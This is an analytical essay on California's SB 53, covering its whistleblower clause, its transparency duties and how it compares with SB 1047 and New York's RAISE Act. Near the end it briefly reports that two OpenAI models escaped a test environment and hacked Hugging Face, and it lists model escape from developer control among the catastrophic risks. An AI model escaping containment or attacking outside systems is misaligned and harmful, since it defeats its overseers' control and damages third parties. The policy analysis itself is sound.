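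Gandhi's argument has some merit. An employee who knows little about a model might report a rumour she has misunderstood, and the company would have to spend time responding. Limiting the clause to people who work on risk makes such mistakes less likely.

But this is a poor reason to exclude outside testers, who often understand the risks better than most employees. It also doesn't explain why protecting trade secrets required covering fewer whistleblowers. No version of the clause protected disclosures to the press or competitors, and the July amendments had already exempted reports to the attorney general from the public records law. A company could still fear that officials would leak a report, but tighter rules for officials would address that fear more directly.

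Some of SB 53's supporters were unhappy with the compromise. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, called the narrower definition "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, had supported the early drafts partly because of their broad protections, and complained that the clause had been "winnowed down to only certain people". The September analysis still listed both groups as supporters, but the staff cautioned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

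#### What Wiener would not say

As the bill's author, Wiener accepted the amendments, but he has not explained this one. Soon after SB 53 passed, he told the Public Press that he could not recall the details of the changes. When the newspaper asked his office who had been involved, a spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions."

The Public Press then requested legislative records. The Senate Rules Committee supplied letters to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. It cited an exemption that allows but does not require the legislature to withhold such records. The newspaper could therefore show what opponents had requested in writing, but not who proposed the new definition or why Wiener agreed to it.

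At an event on 10 November, a reporter asked Wiener whether the law protected employees who raised a concern before any harm occurred. "I think it would be before or after," he said. The Public Press took this as a sign that he did not know his own bill, and reported that the clause mostly covers harm that has already happened.

Wiener was right, although he could have sounded more confident. The newspaper seems to have confused the list of critical safety incidents with the list of what employees may report. Most kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, but the law uses that term to determine whose job qualifies for protection. A covered employee may report a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, which can exist before anyone is hurt.

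He also called the clause "a very bold new step" because it protected reports of practices that might be legal. This was less convincing, since California already protected health care workers who reported unsafe conditions, whether or not the conditions broke a law. SB 1047 would have done the same for a larger group of people in AI.

### Where the former employees were

Organised groups did most of the visible work on SB 53. By September, the list of supporters had grown from 16 to more than 50 and included labour unions, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and the University of California.

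Former lab employees are harder to find. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, was on the list by July. Such lists record only which organisations support a bill, so they do not show whether Kokotajlo did anything more or whether other former employees contacted legislators themselves.

The privacy committee's July analysis does name Kokotajlo, but in a footnote about how soon artificial general intelligence might arrive, where the staff cited *AI 2027*, a scenario he and his colleagues had published that April.

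At the September hearing, both of the bill's supporting witnesses worked for its sponsors. Billen spoke about transparency, and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action spent her two minutes on CalCompute. No speaker introduced themselves as a former AI lab employee.

David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, had a less direct connection. He became an adviser to the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported SB 53, and helped California lawmakers write AI legislation. In September 2024, at the same Senate hearing as Saunders, he described how lobbyists persuade legislators to replace "shall" with "may" and make a bill meaningless "at the 11th hour". The timing of SB 53's cuts broadly matched his description, although he was speaking about technology bills in general.

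In 2024, by contrast, Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote to Newsom about SB 1047, and the bill's sponsors offered journalists interviews with former OpenAI employees. The sponsors probably needed former employees less in 2025, because they could cite the governor's own working group of experts. A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted the group on the growing evidence of catastrophic risk.

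Brundage made the best-documented individual contribution by a former employee, but in criticising OpenAI's August letter he mainly defended the transparency duties.

OpenAI's subpoena to Nathan Calvin of Encode also dates from August, when Wiener was still negotiating. But Calvin did not speak publicly about it until after the signing, so Kokotajlo's and Achiam's reactions came too late to affect the bill.

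## Who and what SB 53 protects

After the September cuts, SB 53 lets a covered employee, whose job includes responsibility for the risk of critical safety incidents, report a serious danger even if it breaks no law. Other employees still depend on section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, which protects only reports of violations. But SB 53 gave them more violations to report by imposing new duties on developers.

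The new rules, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, take up less than three pages of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| | Section 1107.1 | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Covered employees of frontier developers | Any employee |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a violation of SB 53 | A violation of any statute or regulation, including SB 53 |
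| To whom | Attorney general; a federal authority; a person with authority over the employee; a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem | Any government or law enforcement agency; a person with authority over the employee; a colleague who can investigate or fix the problem; a public inquiry |
| Silencing terms it forbids | Rules, policies and contracts | Rules and policies |
| Relatives and suspected whistleblowers | Not mentioned | Protected |
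| Trade secrets | No exclusion | Excluded |

LawAI points out that both sections apply only to people employed under California law. In January 2026, it knew of only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was a large one. There are presumably more now, because developers keep using more computing power.

### What counts as a danger

To report a danger, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that it results from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

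- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

The danger must also be "specific and substantial". The statute doesn't explain what this adds to "foreseeable and material", so a company could argue about both phrases.

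The clause is broader in one way than the rest of SB 53, because it covers dangers from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, meaning general-purpose models of any size. The duty to publish a safety plan concerns only the developer's frontier models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. So a covered employee could report a small model that helps people make nerve gas.

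Many serious harms still don't qualify. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* gives the example of an employee who discloses that some models create emotional attachments in users and contribute to psychotic episodes. Even if these models harmed thousands of people, they would do so one at a time and in none of the three listed ways. LawAI adds that an employee who foresaw 49 deaths could not report them as a catastrophic risk, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

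The law is also unclear about which employees it covers. LawAI thinks the definition could include a large share of a company's staff or only a few members of its safety team. The Labor Code gives some support to the broad reading. Its critical safety incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) if the theft causes loss of property, and anyone who works on information security is arguably responsible for that risk. LawAI expects most employees whose work relates to AI safety to be covered, but a court may have to decide.

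Companies will have to decide sooner which employees are covered, because they must notify those employees of their rights. As under SB 1047, they can either display a notice at work or send one each year for employees to acknowledge. An employee who has acknowledged a notice would have a good argument if the company later denied that she was covered.

### Where a report can go

Covered employees can report either inside the company or directly to the authorities. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. This hardly matters, because the federal attorney general can receive reports anyway as a federal authority. She and LawAI also doubt that a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. That uncertainty is more serious, since Saunders took his warnings about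 OpenAI to a Senate subcommittee.

Companies report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but covered employees are not protected if they report a danger there that breaks no law. Section 1102.5 does protect them when they report a violation of law to the office, because it is a government agency.

Covered employees may use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. Section 1102.7, in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, requires officials to keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review, so LawAI is not quite right that reports to the authorities carry no guarantee of confidentiality. SB 53 also kept the July exemption from the public records law.

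Whistleblowers' confidentiality has weaker protection when the attorney general shares their reports. The attorney general may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. That list does not include the whistleblower's confidentiality, which SB 53 expressly protects only in the anonymised summary of reports that the attorney general must produce each year from 2027.

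Reporting a danger may also achieve little if the company has broken no law. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases, and that no federal agency has established authority over these risks. Officials may only be able to pass the warning on.

#### The internal channel

A large developer must also give covered employees a "reasonable" way to report dangers and SB 53 violations anonymously inside the company. It must update the whistleblower monthly and report to officers and directors quarterly, two requirements carried over from SB 1047.

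LawAI welcomes the quarterly reports because they let the board see whether managers are dealing with employees' concerns. But it also warns that an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, while the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If her belief is honest but poorly founded, she depends on her anonymity, and the statute doesn't stop the company from trying to identify her. Identifying her will be easier if few people can use the channel.

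Section 1107.1 protects reports to people with authority over the employee and to covered colleagues who can investigate. If a company chose an in-house lawyer who was neither to run its reporting channel, it might argue that an employee who used the channel had reported a danger to the wrong person. A court would probably reject this argument, because the legislature is very unlikely to have meant to require a channel that employees could not safely use.

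### If the company retaliates

The main sentence of section 1107.1 is badly written. Read literally, it forbids a developer to make or enforce a "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that prevents protected disclosures or retaliates against employees who make them, and firing someone is none of those things. A court would almost certainly treat the sentence as a ban on retaliation, because the provisions after it would make little sense otherwise and the legislature instructed courts to interpret the act liberally.

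SB 53 kept the burden-shifting rule from its March 2025 version. Suppose a researcher calls the hotline, and two weeks later the company fires her, citing poor performance. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her for her performance alone. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court confirmed that a similar test governs claims under section 1102.5, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025).

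The researcher can also ask for an injunction, which might let her return to work while the case continues. To get one, she only has to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The injunction stays in force if the company appeals, but the company may still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

The law is less clear about how much money she could recover. A court may make the company pay her legal fees if she wins, but section 1107.1 doesn't mention back pay or damages. Luskin expects this omission to cause further litigation, and contrasts it with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which whistleblowers can receive back pay with interest. An employee who reports a violation can avoid some of the uncertainty by also suing under section 1102.5, which allows damages. The California Department of Industrial Relations tells employers in a notice that they may have to pay lost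 wages under that section.

Luskin also asks whether an employee could still bring a common-law claim that her dismissal violated public policy. The employee probably could, because SB 53 preserves remedies under "all other laws of this state".

#### The $10,000 penalty

LawAI describes the $10,000 penalty for retaliation as a weakness of SB 53, but the penalty may not apply when a company punishes an employee for reporting a danger that breaks no law. Section 1102.5 imposes the penalty for violations "of this section". This retaliation violates section 1107.1, which has no penalty of its own.

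Section 98.6 of the Labor Code may fill this gap. It carries the same maximum penalty for retaliation against employees who exercise their Labor Code rights, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*. The June 2026 version of that document, which lists the retaliation laws the Labor Commissioner enforces, includes section 1102.5 but not section 1107.1. The department may not have updated the list, since section 1107.1 refers to administrative proceedings. Employees normally have one year to complain to the commissioner.

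A large developer that lies about following its safety plan faces a penalty of up to $1 million. If it then fires the employee who exposed the lie, the penalty for the firing is at most a hundredth of that amount, although the employee could also sue for damages.

She might have to bring her claim in private arbitration, because SB 53 does not cancel agreements to arbitrate. Another California law prohibits employers from forcing employees to accept such agreements, but a court order bars the Labor Commissioner from enforcing it where the Federal Arbitration Act applies. Luskin prefers the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Grassley proposed in May 2025, partly because it would void these agreements.

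### An evaluator who finds a false statement

Suppose a safety evaluator at a large developer finds that its new model gives expert-level help with biological weapons, and the company then announces that its tests found no serious risk. She is almost certainly a covered employee, because assessing such risks is her job.

SB 53 handles this case best. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, so the evaluator has a violation to report. She may report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a covered colleague who can investigate. Under section 1102.5, she could also report it to any other government agency. She may also report the danger itself, even if the company's announcement turns out to be lawful.

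The company would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. The evaluator might not know what the executives believed when they approved the announcement, but she needs only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation.

SB 53 would not protect her if she corrected the announcement on social media. She would also have a weaker case if the false statement concerned something else, such as how often the model gives wrong medical advice. Such a statement might break a consumer protection law, in which case section 1102.5 would cover her report, but it would not violate SB 53.

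### A contractor who finds weapons assistance

Suppose an outside specialist discovers the same ability while testing the model under contract. The danger would probably qualify as a catastrophic risk unless the model only repeated information available in a similar form elsewhere. But section 1107.1 protects employees, and lawmakers removed contractors from it in September 2025. If the specialist is truly independent, the developer can end her contract for going to the attorney general.

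She may still count as an employee even though her agreement calls her a "contractor." Under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 2775*, California presumes that someone who works for pay is an employee for the purposes of the Labor Code. To overcome that presumption, the company must prove, among other things, that it does not control how she does the work and that the work falls outside its usual business. The second point may be difficult to prove when an AI developer hires someone to test AI models.

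LawAI suggests that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts might count as employees. The presumption could help some others too, although it has exceptions for certain professionals and for dealings between businesses. A contractor deciding whether to report a dangerous model would need legal advice to know whether she was protected.

If she works for a testing firm that the developer has hired, section 1107.1 would not stop that firm from firing her, because the section restricts only frontier developers. Section 1102.5 does bind the testing firm, and in some cases also a client that uses workers supplied by another company. But it would protect her only if she reported a violation of law, and the model's ability to assist with weapons is not in itself a violation.

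The definition of a covered employee refers to "an employee" without specifying the employer. A lawyer could therefore argue that a developer is barred from enforcing a secrecy agreement against an outside testing firm's staff. This argument would probably fail, because the legislature deleted an express provision on outside testing firms, and the rest of the section seems to be about the developer's own workforce.

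### An engineer who sees a release skip review

Suppose managers at an AI company release a new model before its safety review is finished, similar to the GPT-4 test in India that Saunders and Kokotajlo cited in 2024. An engineer who sees this but builds the company's app and has no responsibility for safety isn't a covered employee. She cannot rely on section 1107.1, even if she has good reason to think the model is dangerous.

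She may still have a violation to report. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety plans, and those plans must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model. If the company has promised to finish the review before release, skipping it breaks the law. The engineer can then report it to any government agency, her manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, even if nobody has been harmed. She may also refuse to help with the release if helping would mean taking part in the violation.

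Because the plan is public, she can check what the company promised. But if the review is only an internal procedure, or the plan lets managers waive it, her position is little better than it was before SB 53. The same is true if her employer is a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less, since it doesn't have to publish or follow a plan.

Section 1102.5 also does not apply to employers' actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of "trade secret information", according to the text on FindLaw. If the engineer's report includes details of how the model works, the company may argue that she has lost her protection. The federal immunity for trade secret disclosures might protect her from a lawsuit, but it would not expressly stop the company from firing her. She would be safer describing the skipped review without technical details. Section 1107.1 has no such exclusion,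 so a covered employee runs less risk.

The test in India itself would be difficult to report even under today's law. Outside estimates put the computing power used to train GPT-4 below SB 53's threshold for a frontier model. Microsoft, which showed the model to users, would not have been bound by OpenAI's safety plan. OpenAI might also have argued that it had shared the model mainly for evaluation, which SB 53 does not count as deployment. Whether an employee was protected would have depended on whether she had reasonable cause to believe there was a violation despite all this.

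### A researcher who talks to an outsider

Neither section protects a covered employee who believes her company is hiding a catastrophic risk and sends her evidence to an independent testing organisation. Such an organisation is not a government agency and has no authority over her, even if its staff understand the danger better than any official. The issue became pressing in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that, by one researcher's account, concerned communication with an outside evaluator.

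A researcher could safely take evidence to CAISI, the federal agency that tests models, because SB 53 protects disclosures to federal authorities. If her job includes briefing outside evaluators, she can tell them whatever the company has allowed her to share, but she takes a risk if she tells them more.

A journalist is not a permitted recipient either. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not expressly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. Nor does it protect an employee who goes public after telling the attorney general and getting no response, so SB 53, like SB 1047, did not adopt Right to Warn's fourth principle.

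If an employee has spoken to both the attorney general and a journalist, SB 53 protects only her report to the attorney general. Once she shows that this report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have fired her anyway for talking to the journalist. A company with a strict and consistently enforced secrecy policy might well succeed.

Another law, section 232.5 of the Labor Code, might occasionally help. It protects employees who disclose information about their working conditions, and the Department of Industrial Relations' description of it does not limit whom they may tell. An employee who tells a reporter that managers gave her team three days to do a month's testing is arguably describing her working conditions, but she is not if she describes what the model can do.

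SB 53 prohibits agreements that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, which do not include public statements. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says that the law prohibits confidentiality agreements that would bar employees from speaking publicly, but the text of the law does not support this. An employee who relied on the article and spoke publicly could lose her job.

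### People who have left, and their equity

SB 53 does not mention former employees. It defines a covered employee, in the present tense, as one who is "responsible" for certain risks, and someone who has left the company no longer has that responsibility. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would expressly cover former employees and independent contractors.

Protection may therefore depend on when a person makes a report. If a researcher reports a danger and the company then fires her, she is protected, because she was an employee when she made the report. If she resigns in March and goes to the attorney general in May, it is unclear whether the company may punish her. Section 1102.5 also bars a new employer from retaliating against someone for having used their rights under that section at a previous job.

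The ban on silencing contracts should help people who are about to leave. An exit agreement that stopped a covered employee from contacting the attorney general would be unlawful if she signed it while still employed. The company might argue that it could enforce an older agreement against her once she had left. A court that interpreted the act liberally, as instructed, would have good reason to reject that argument, because a ban that expired on an employee's last day would be nearly worthless.

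Employees outside the safety team have less protection. SB 53 bars developers from making contracts that stop *covered* employees from reporting violations of law. Section 1102.5 applies to all employees but does not mention contracts, so employees who aren't covered face the same uncertainty as under SB 53's March text.

#### Does the ban reach equity?

SB 53 does not expressly bar companies from taking away vested equity. Still, a contract that cancelled a covered employee's equity for reporting a danger to the attorney general would almost certainly be unlawful, because a clumsily worded sentence in section 1107.1 forbids contracts that retaliate against employees for protected reports.

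OpenAI's old exit agreement penalised any criticism of the company. SB 53 would prevent a company from using such a term against a covered employee who made a protected report, but not against someone who criticised the company in a newspaper. The law therefore largely does not cover the practice that made Kokotajlo risk most of his family's wealth.

The San Francisco Public Press rightly complained that SB 53 does not address equity clawbacks, but it misread section 1107.2, which provides that "loss of value of equity" is not damage to property. The newspaper took this to limit what a whistleblower could sue to recover. Property damage matters in these sections only for deciding whether a risk is catastrophic or an event is a critical safety incident. Under the rule, a $1 billion fall in a company's share price is not a catastrophe. The rule does not prevent a whistleblower from claiming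 the value of her own lost shares.

A fired employee can lose equity even without a special clause. Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik De Blouw's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* describes a lawsuit by an engineer named Kim, who alleges that he forfeited equity compensation when xAI fired him. For employees like him, the uncertainty about damages under section 1107.1 could matter more than the $10,000 penalty.

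### Must someone already have been hurt?

Any employee may report a violation of SB 53, such as a false statement or a skipped review, whether or not it has hurt anyone. The Public Press's claim that SB 53 mostly covers past harm is therefore too strong for legal violations, as it is for catastrophic risks. The newspaper's own table comparing SB 53 with other laws lists both a "predicted rogue AI catastrophe" and a violation of law among the things employees can report.

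Luskin, too, confuses critical safety incidents with reportable dangers when she objects that concerns should not have to result in such "dramatic occurrences". She also writes that whistleblowers would have to show that the risk is foreseeable and material, but they need only reasonable cause to believe that it is.

The same distinction partly answers a complaint by Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, who told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The statute doesn't require proof. But Rosenberg is right that an employee must have some basis for thinking the harm could pass a very high threshold. A researcher may know that a model can break into computer systems without knowing whether the damage would be $10 million or $2 billion. LawAI also worries that this uncertainty will discourage people from coming forward.

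SB 53's thresholds can leave out hacks by AI models. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, but this did not trigger the law's reporting duty, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). A covered employee who had foreseen the escape could have warned the attorney general only if she had reason to fear catastrophic damage. Wiener later said the failure to cover the hack was a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

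In November 2026, Newsom's administration recommended expanding incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). This could also affect whistleblowers, because the definition of a critical safety incident determines who is a covered employee. But the Labor Code has its own copy of that definition, so lawmakers would have to amend that copy too.

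### Comparison with other industries

The Public Press compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for the aviation, motor vehicle and rail industries. According to its table, the federal laws protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard or a violation of law. California's health care law protects patients as well as workers, and none of these laws limits protection to reports of dangers that could kill 50 people.

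The comparison makes the aviation law look somewhat broader than it is, since the federal statute protects reports of violations of aviation safety rules rather than of hazards in general. But those rules are so extensive that a serious hazard will usually break one. AI has few such rules, yet SB 53 does not protect most AI employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

The newspaper's criticism is most convincing on who is protected. Airlines and railways also have trade secrets, and their mechanics sometimes misjudge a hazard, but Congress did not limit whistleblower protection in those industries to employees with safety jobs. Wiener defended SB 53 to legislators as a balanced, "light touch" bill. That may fairly describe its demands on companies, but letting an engineer call the attorney general would not burden them much either.

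LawAI criticizes the narrow definition but also offers the best argument for it. The people responsible for managing critical safety incidents are likely to understand the risks best, so their reports should be better informed. A state office with few AI specialists might prefer a few reports from people who ran the tests to many secondhand ones.

But the reasonable cause requirement already deals with much of this problem. An accountant who repeats a rumour would probably not meet it, while one who accidentally received the full test results might, and limiting protection by job excludes them both.

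## The transparency duties they asked for

California protects most AI employees only if they report a violation of law, so what they can safely report depends on what the law requires of their employer. Former lab employees wanted the law to require more openness. Right to Warn complained in June 2024 that AI companies had to share too little about risk, but its four principles would have required companies that adopted them only to let employees speak, not to publish anything themselves. Kokotajlo proposed specific disclosures four months later.

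### Kokotajlo and Ball's proposal

Kokotajlo wrote his proposal with Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, a think tank. The two had disagreed about SB 1047, and still did when their article appeared about two weeks after Newsom's veto. In Time's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they proposed four measures, which a legislature could impose or companies could adopt voluntarily:

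- A company should tell the public when it first observes a major new capability in a model, even if it is still developing that model. Its own safety plan would define what counts as major. It would not have to explain how it achieved the capability, and the federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
- A company should publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution for Claude.
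- A company should publish its safety cases, meaning its arguments that its models will pursue their intended goals, or at least will not cause a catastrophe. It could redact sensitive details.
- The law should protect employees who report violations of law or extreme risks. Kokotajlo and Ball thought the final whistleblower clause of SB 1047 was "reasonably close to the ideal" and suggested starting from it.

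Kokotajlo and Ball argued that the companies rarely publish their most advanced research, so the public, and even many experts, do not know what they would be regulating. They warned that voters might therefore support ill-informed laws or fail to demand necessary ones. They also feared that a company might build a system of world-changing ability while only its own staff and a few senior officials knew about it.

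They included whistleblower protections because they thought these were essential to hold companies to the law and "to their own commitments". A published commitment gives an employee something definite to report, such as the company's failure to finish tests it promised to complete before a release. Without one, she can only argue that the company is being reckless, and her colleagues may disagree. Publication also works better with whistleblowers, because outsiders who read a safety case cannot tell whether the company left out an alarming test result.

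Anthropic made the same connection in its own proposal for transparency rules. It wanted each company's published framework to describe how employees could raise concerns about the framework and what protected them from retaliation. SB 53 does not require frameworks to cover this, but it separately requires large developers to run an internal reporting channel.

Kokotajlo and Ball did not ask for outside audits or a ban on releasing dangerous models, and they specified that regulators would not have to approve the safety cases. Kokotajlo had supported SB 1047, which contained both, so he presumably left them out to reach agreement with Ball. They described transparency as "lower-downside and more likely to gain widespread support" than other regulation. They were right about the support, at least in California and New York, which both kept the duties to publish. Neither state enacted audits,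 and New York repealed its release ban about three months after the governor signed it.

### What the two states require

The table compares SB 1047 with SB 53 and two versions of New York's law. The legislature passed the first version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in June 2025. The March 2026 amendment, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced almost all of it and is the version that will take effect in January 2027.

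| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes, precise enough for outsiders to check compliance | Yes, for large developers | Yes | Yes, for large developers |
| Risk assessment before release | Assess the model; keep test records that others could replicate | Large developers publish summaries of their assessments and the results | Describe a testing procedure; keep test records that others could replicate | As in SB 53 |
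| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Ban on false statements | Only if the statement also broke another state law | Yes, except for reasonable statements made in good faith | Yes, if the developer made them knowingly | As in SB 53 |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No | No | No |
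| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30%, for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten topics. These include how the developer decides whether a model's abilities could be catastrophic, reduces the risk, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer must follow the framework and review it every year.

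A large developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part in them. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. SB 53 does not set a safety standard for either group. The privacy committee's staff wrote that the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

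Kokotajlo and Ball got only part of what they wanted from these duties. Neither state requires a company to publish the goals it trains its models to follow. The risk assessment summaries resemble a safety case, but a company does not have to publish the full argument that its model is safe.

The former employees got the least of what they wanted on disclosure of capabilities still in development. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish risk assessments for models they used internally. In September 2025, lawmakers replaced this requirement with confidential summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. A company can therefore tell a few state officials about a dangerous internal model without telling the public, which is close to the situation Kokotajlo and Ball had warned about.

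Trade groups reasonably feared that criminals or foreign governments might obtain even the confidential summaries, but that is a better argument for withholding details than for withholding everything. Kokotajlo and Ball had asked only for disclosure that a model had reached a capability, and would have let the company remain anonymous.

New York's amended law copies most of California's wording, but some differences may matter. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also make rules and consider additional publication requirements. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* notes that California gave its agency no comparable power. If companies publish vague frameworks, New York may be able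 to demand better ones without a new law.

### Why the release ban and the audits fell away

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included a release ban, partly because he objected to strict standards for basic uses of large models. His experts then recommended a "trust but verify" approach that relied heavily on disclosure.

Senator Scott Wiener added the transparency duties in July 2025. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he presented them as building on the experts' report, and he did not bring back the release ban. This helped win over Anthropic, which praised SB 53 for using disclosure requirements instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

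One good argument against a release ban is that competent researchers disagree about what an unreasonable risk is, so a company might learn that it had broken the law only when a prosecutor said so. But without a ban, a company could publish an honest assessment showing that its new model gives expert-level help with biological weapons, then release the model anyway. SB 53 would stop the release only if the company's own framework ruled it out.

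Newsom's experts had emphasised independent evaluation, and the July version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030. Lawmakers removed this requirement in September, and the privacy committee's staff listed its removal first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The San Francisco Public Press article *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) likewise attributed the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying.

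A company probably cannot verify its own compliance to a sceptic's satisfaction. Under SB 1047, auditors would have seen unredacted documents and listed any breaches they found, and the developer would have published a redacted copy of their report. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but no independent person has to check whether the developer follows its framework.

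Without the audits, California now has to rely on companies and their staff to reveal a breach, which makes whistleblowers more important. But the amendments that removed the audits also removed contractors from the whistleblower clause, so an outside tester who found a breach might not be protected.

New York lawmakers had already dropped annual audits from the RAISE Act when they passed it in June 2025, and the bill they passed had no section protecting employees. Cooley reports that Hochul signed a law containing both and that the March amendment removed them, but Cooley was apparently describing an earlier version of the bill.

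The release ban lasted longer in New York. It was still in the bill when Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature then repealed it as part of her bargain with the bill's sponsors. She had complained that the bill's obligations were too vague, so a ban that depended on the word "unreasonable" was an obvious target. Removing it also brought New York into line with California, the main aim of the negotiations.

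### How a broken promise becomes a violation

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that two managers will approve every download of an unreleased model's weights.

1. Engineers complain that the approvals slow them down, and the company quietly stops requiring the second one.
2. An accountant who uses the download records to calculate storage costs notices that dozens of downloads had only one approval.
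3. She reads the framework on the company's website. Because SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, she has good reason to think that the company has broken a state law.
4. She tells the attorney general's office. Section 1102.5 protects her, whatever her job is, because she has reasonable cause to believe that she is reporting a violation. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for people who are not covered employees.
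5. The attorney general can sue the company for a penalty of up to $1 million.

Before SB 53, the third step would have failed, because the company would have broken just its own policy. Now the accountant only has to compare what the company promised with what it did. She does not have to show that the lapse was dangerous, or know whether anyone stole the model or whether a thief could kill more than 50 people with it.

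William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told the Senate in 2024 about weak security at the company. If SB 53 had applied while he worked there, and OpenAI had published specific promises about security, he might have had a violation to report.

### Where the link fails

The accountant's case depends on a precise promise. If the company had written in its framework only that it "maintains appropriate access controls", she would have had to argue about whether one approval was appropriate. SB 1047 would have addressed this by requiring safety plans to state their requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. SB 53 has no such rule. In September 2025, the trade groups thanked lawmakers for changing how much detail a framework needed.

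A precise framework also carries a risk for the company that writes it, because an employee could later accuse the company of breaking any specific promise. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise it to promise as little as possible. Competition for customers and staff may encourage companies to promise more, and a company whose framework said almost nothing could face penalties for failing to publish a compliant one. SB 53 still gives companies some reason to be vague, though New York's requirement to describe things "in detail" should make that harder.

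A large developer can also change the promises in its framework, and SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and a justification. If the company in the example had formally dropped the second approval last week, the accountant might be reading an outdated version. She would probably still have reasonable cause to believe there was a violation, but the attorney general might find none.

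A company may also redact its framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify what it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Details about security are among the most likely to be redacted, so an employee outside the security team may never see the passage that her company has violated.

#### The good-faith exception

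Suppose the company also announces that it has followed its framework throughout the year. The announcement is false, but SB 53 exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The executives might escape a penalty for it if they had made sensible checks and nobody had told them about the missing approvals.

The exception does not excuse the missing approvals, because a large developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty even if everything it says about the framework is honest. The exception also requires a statement to have been reasonable, so executives who never asked whether staff were following the framework could not rely on sincerity alone. New York's original text was more lenient because it banned only knowingly false statements.

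The exception causes more trouble when a company describes risks rather than its own conduct. An employee may think a model is dangerous while the executives sincerely believe it isn't. If their view is reasonable, the company can publish it, and the employee may have no violation to report. She must then show that she is a covered employee and that the danger is catastrophic.

#### Smaller developers

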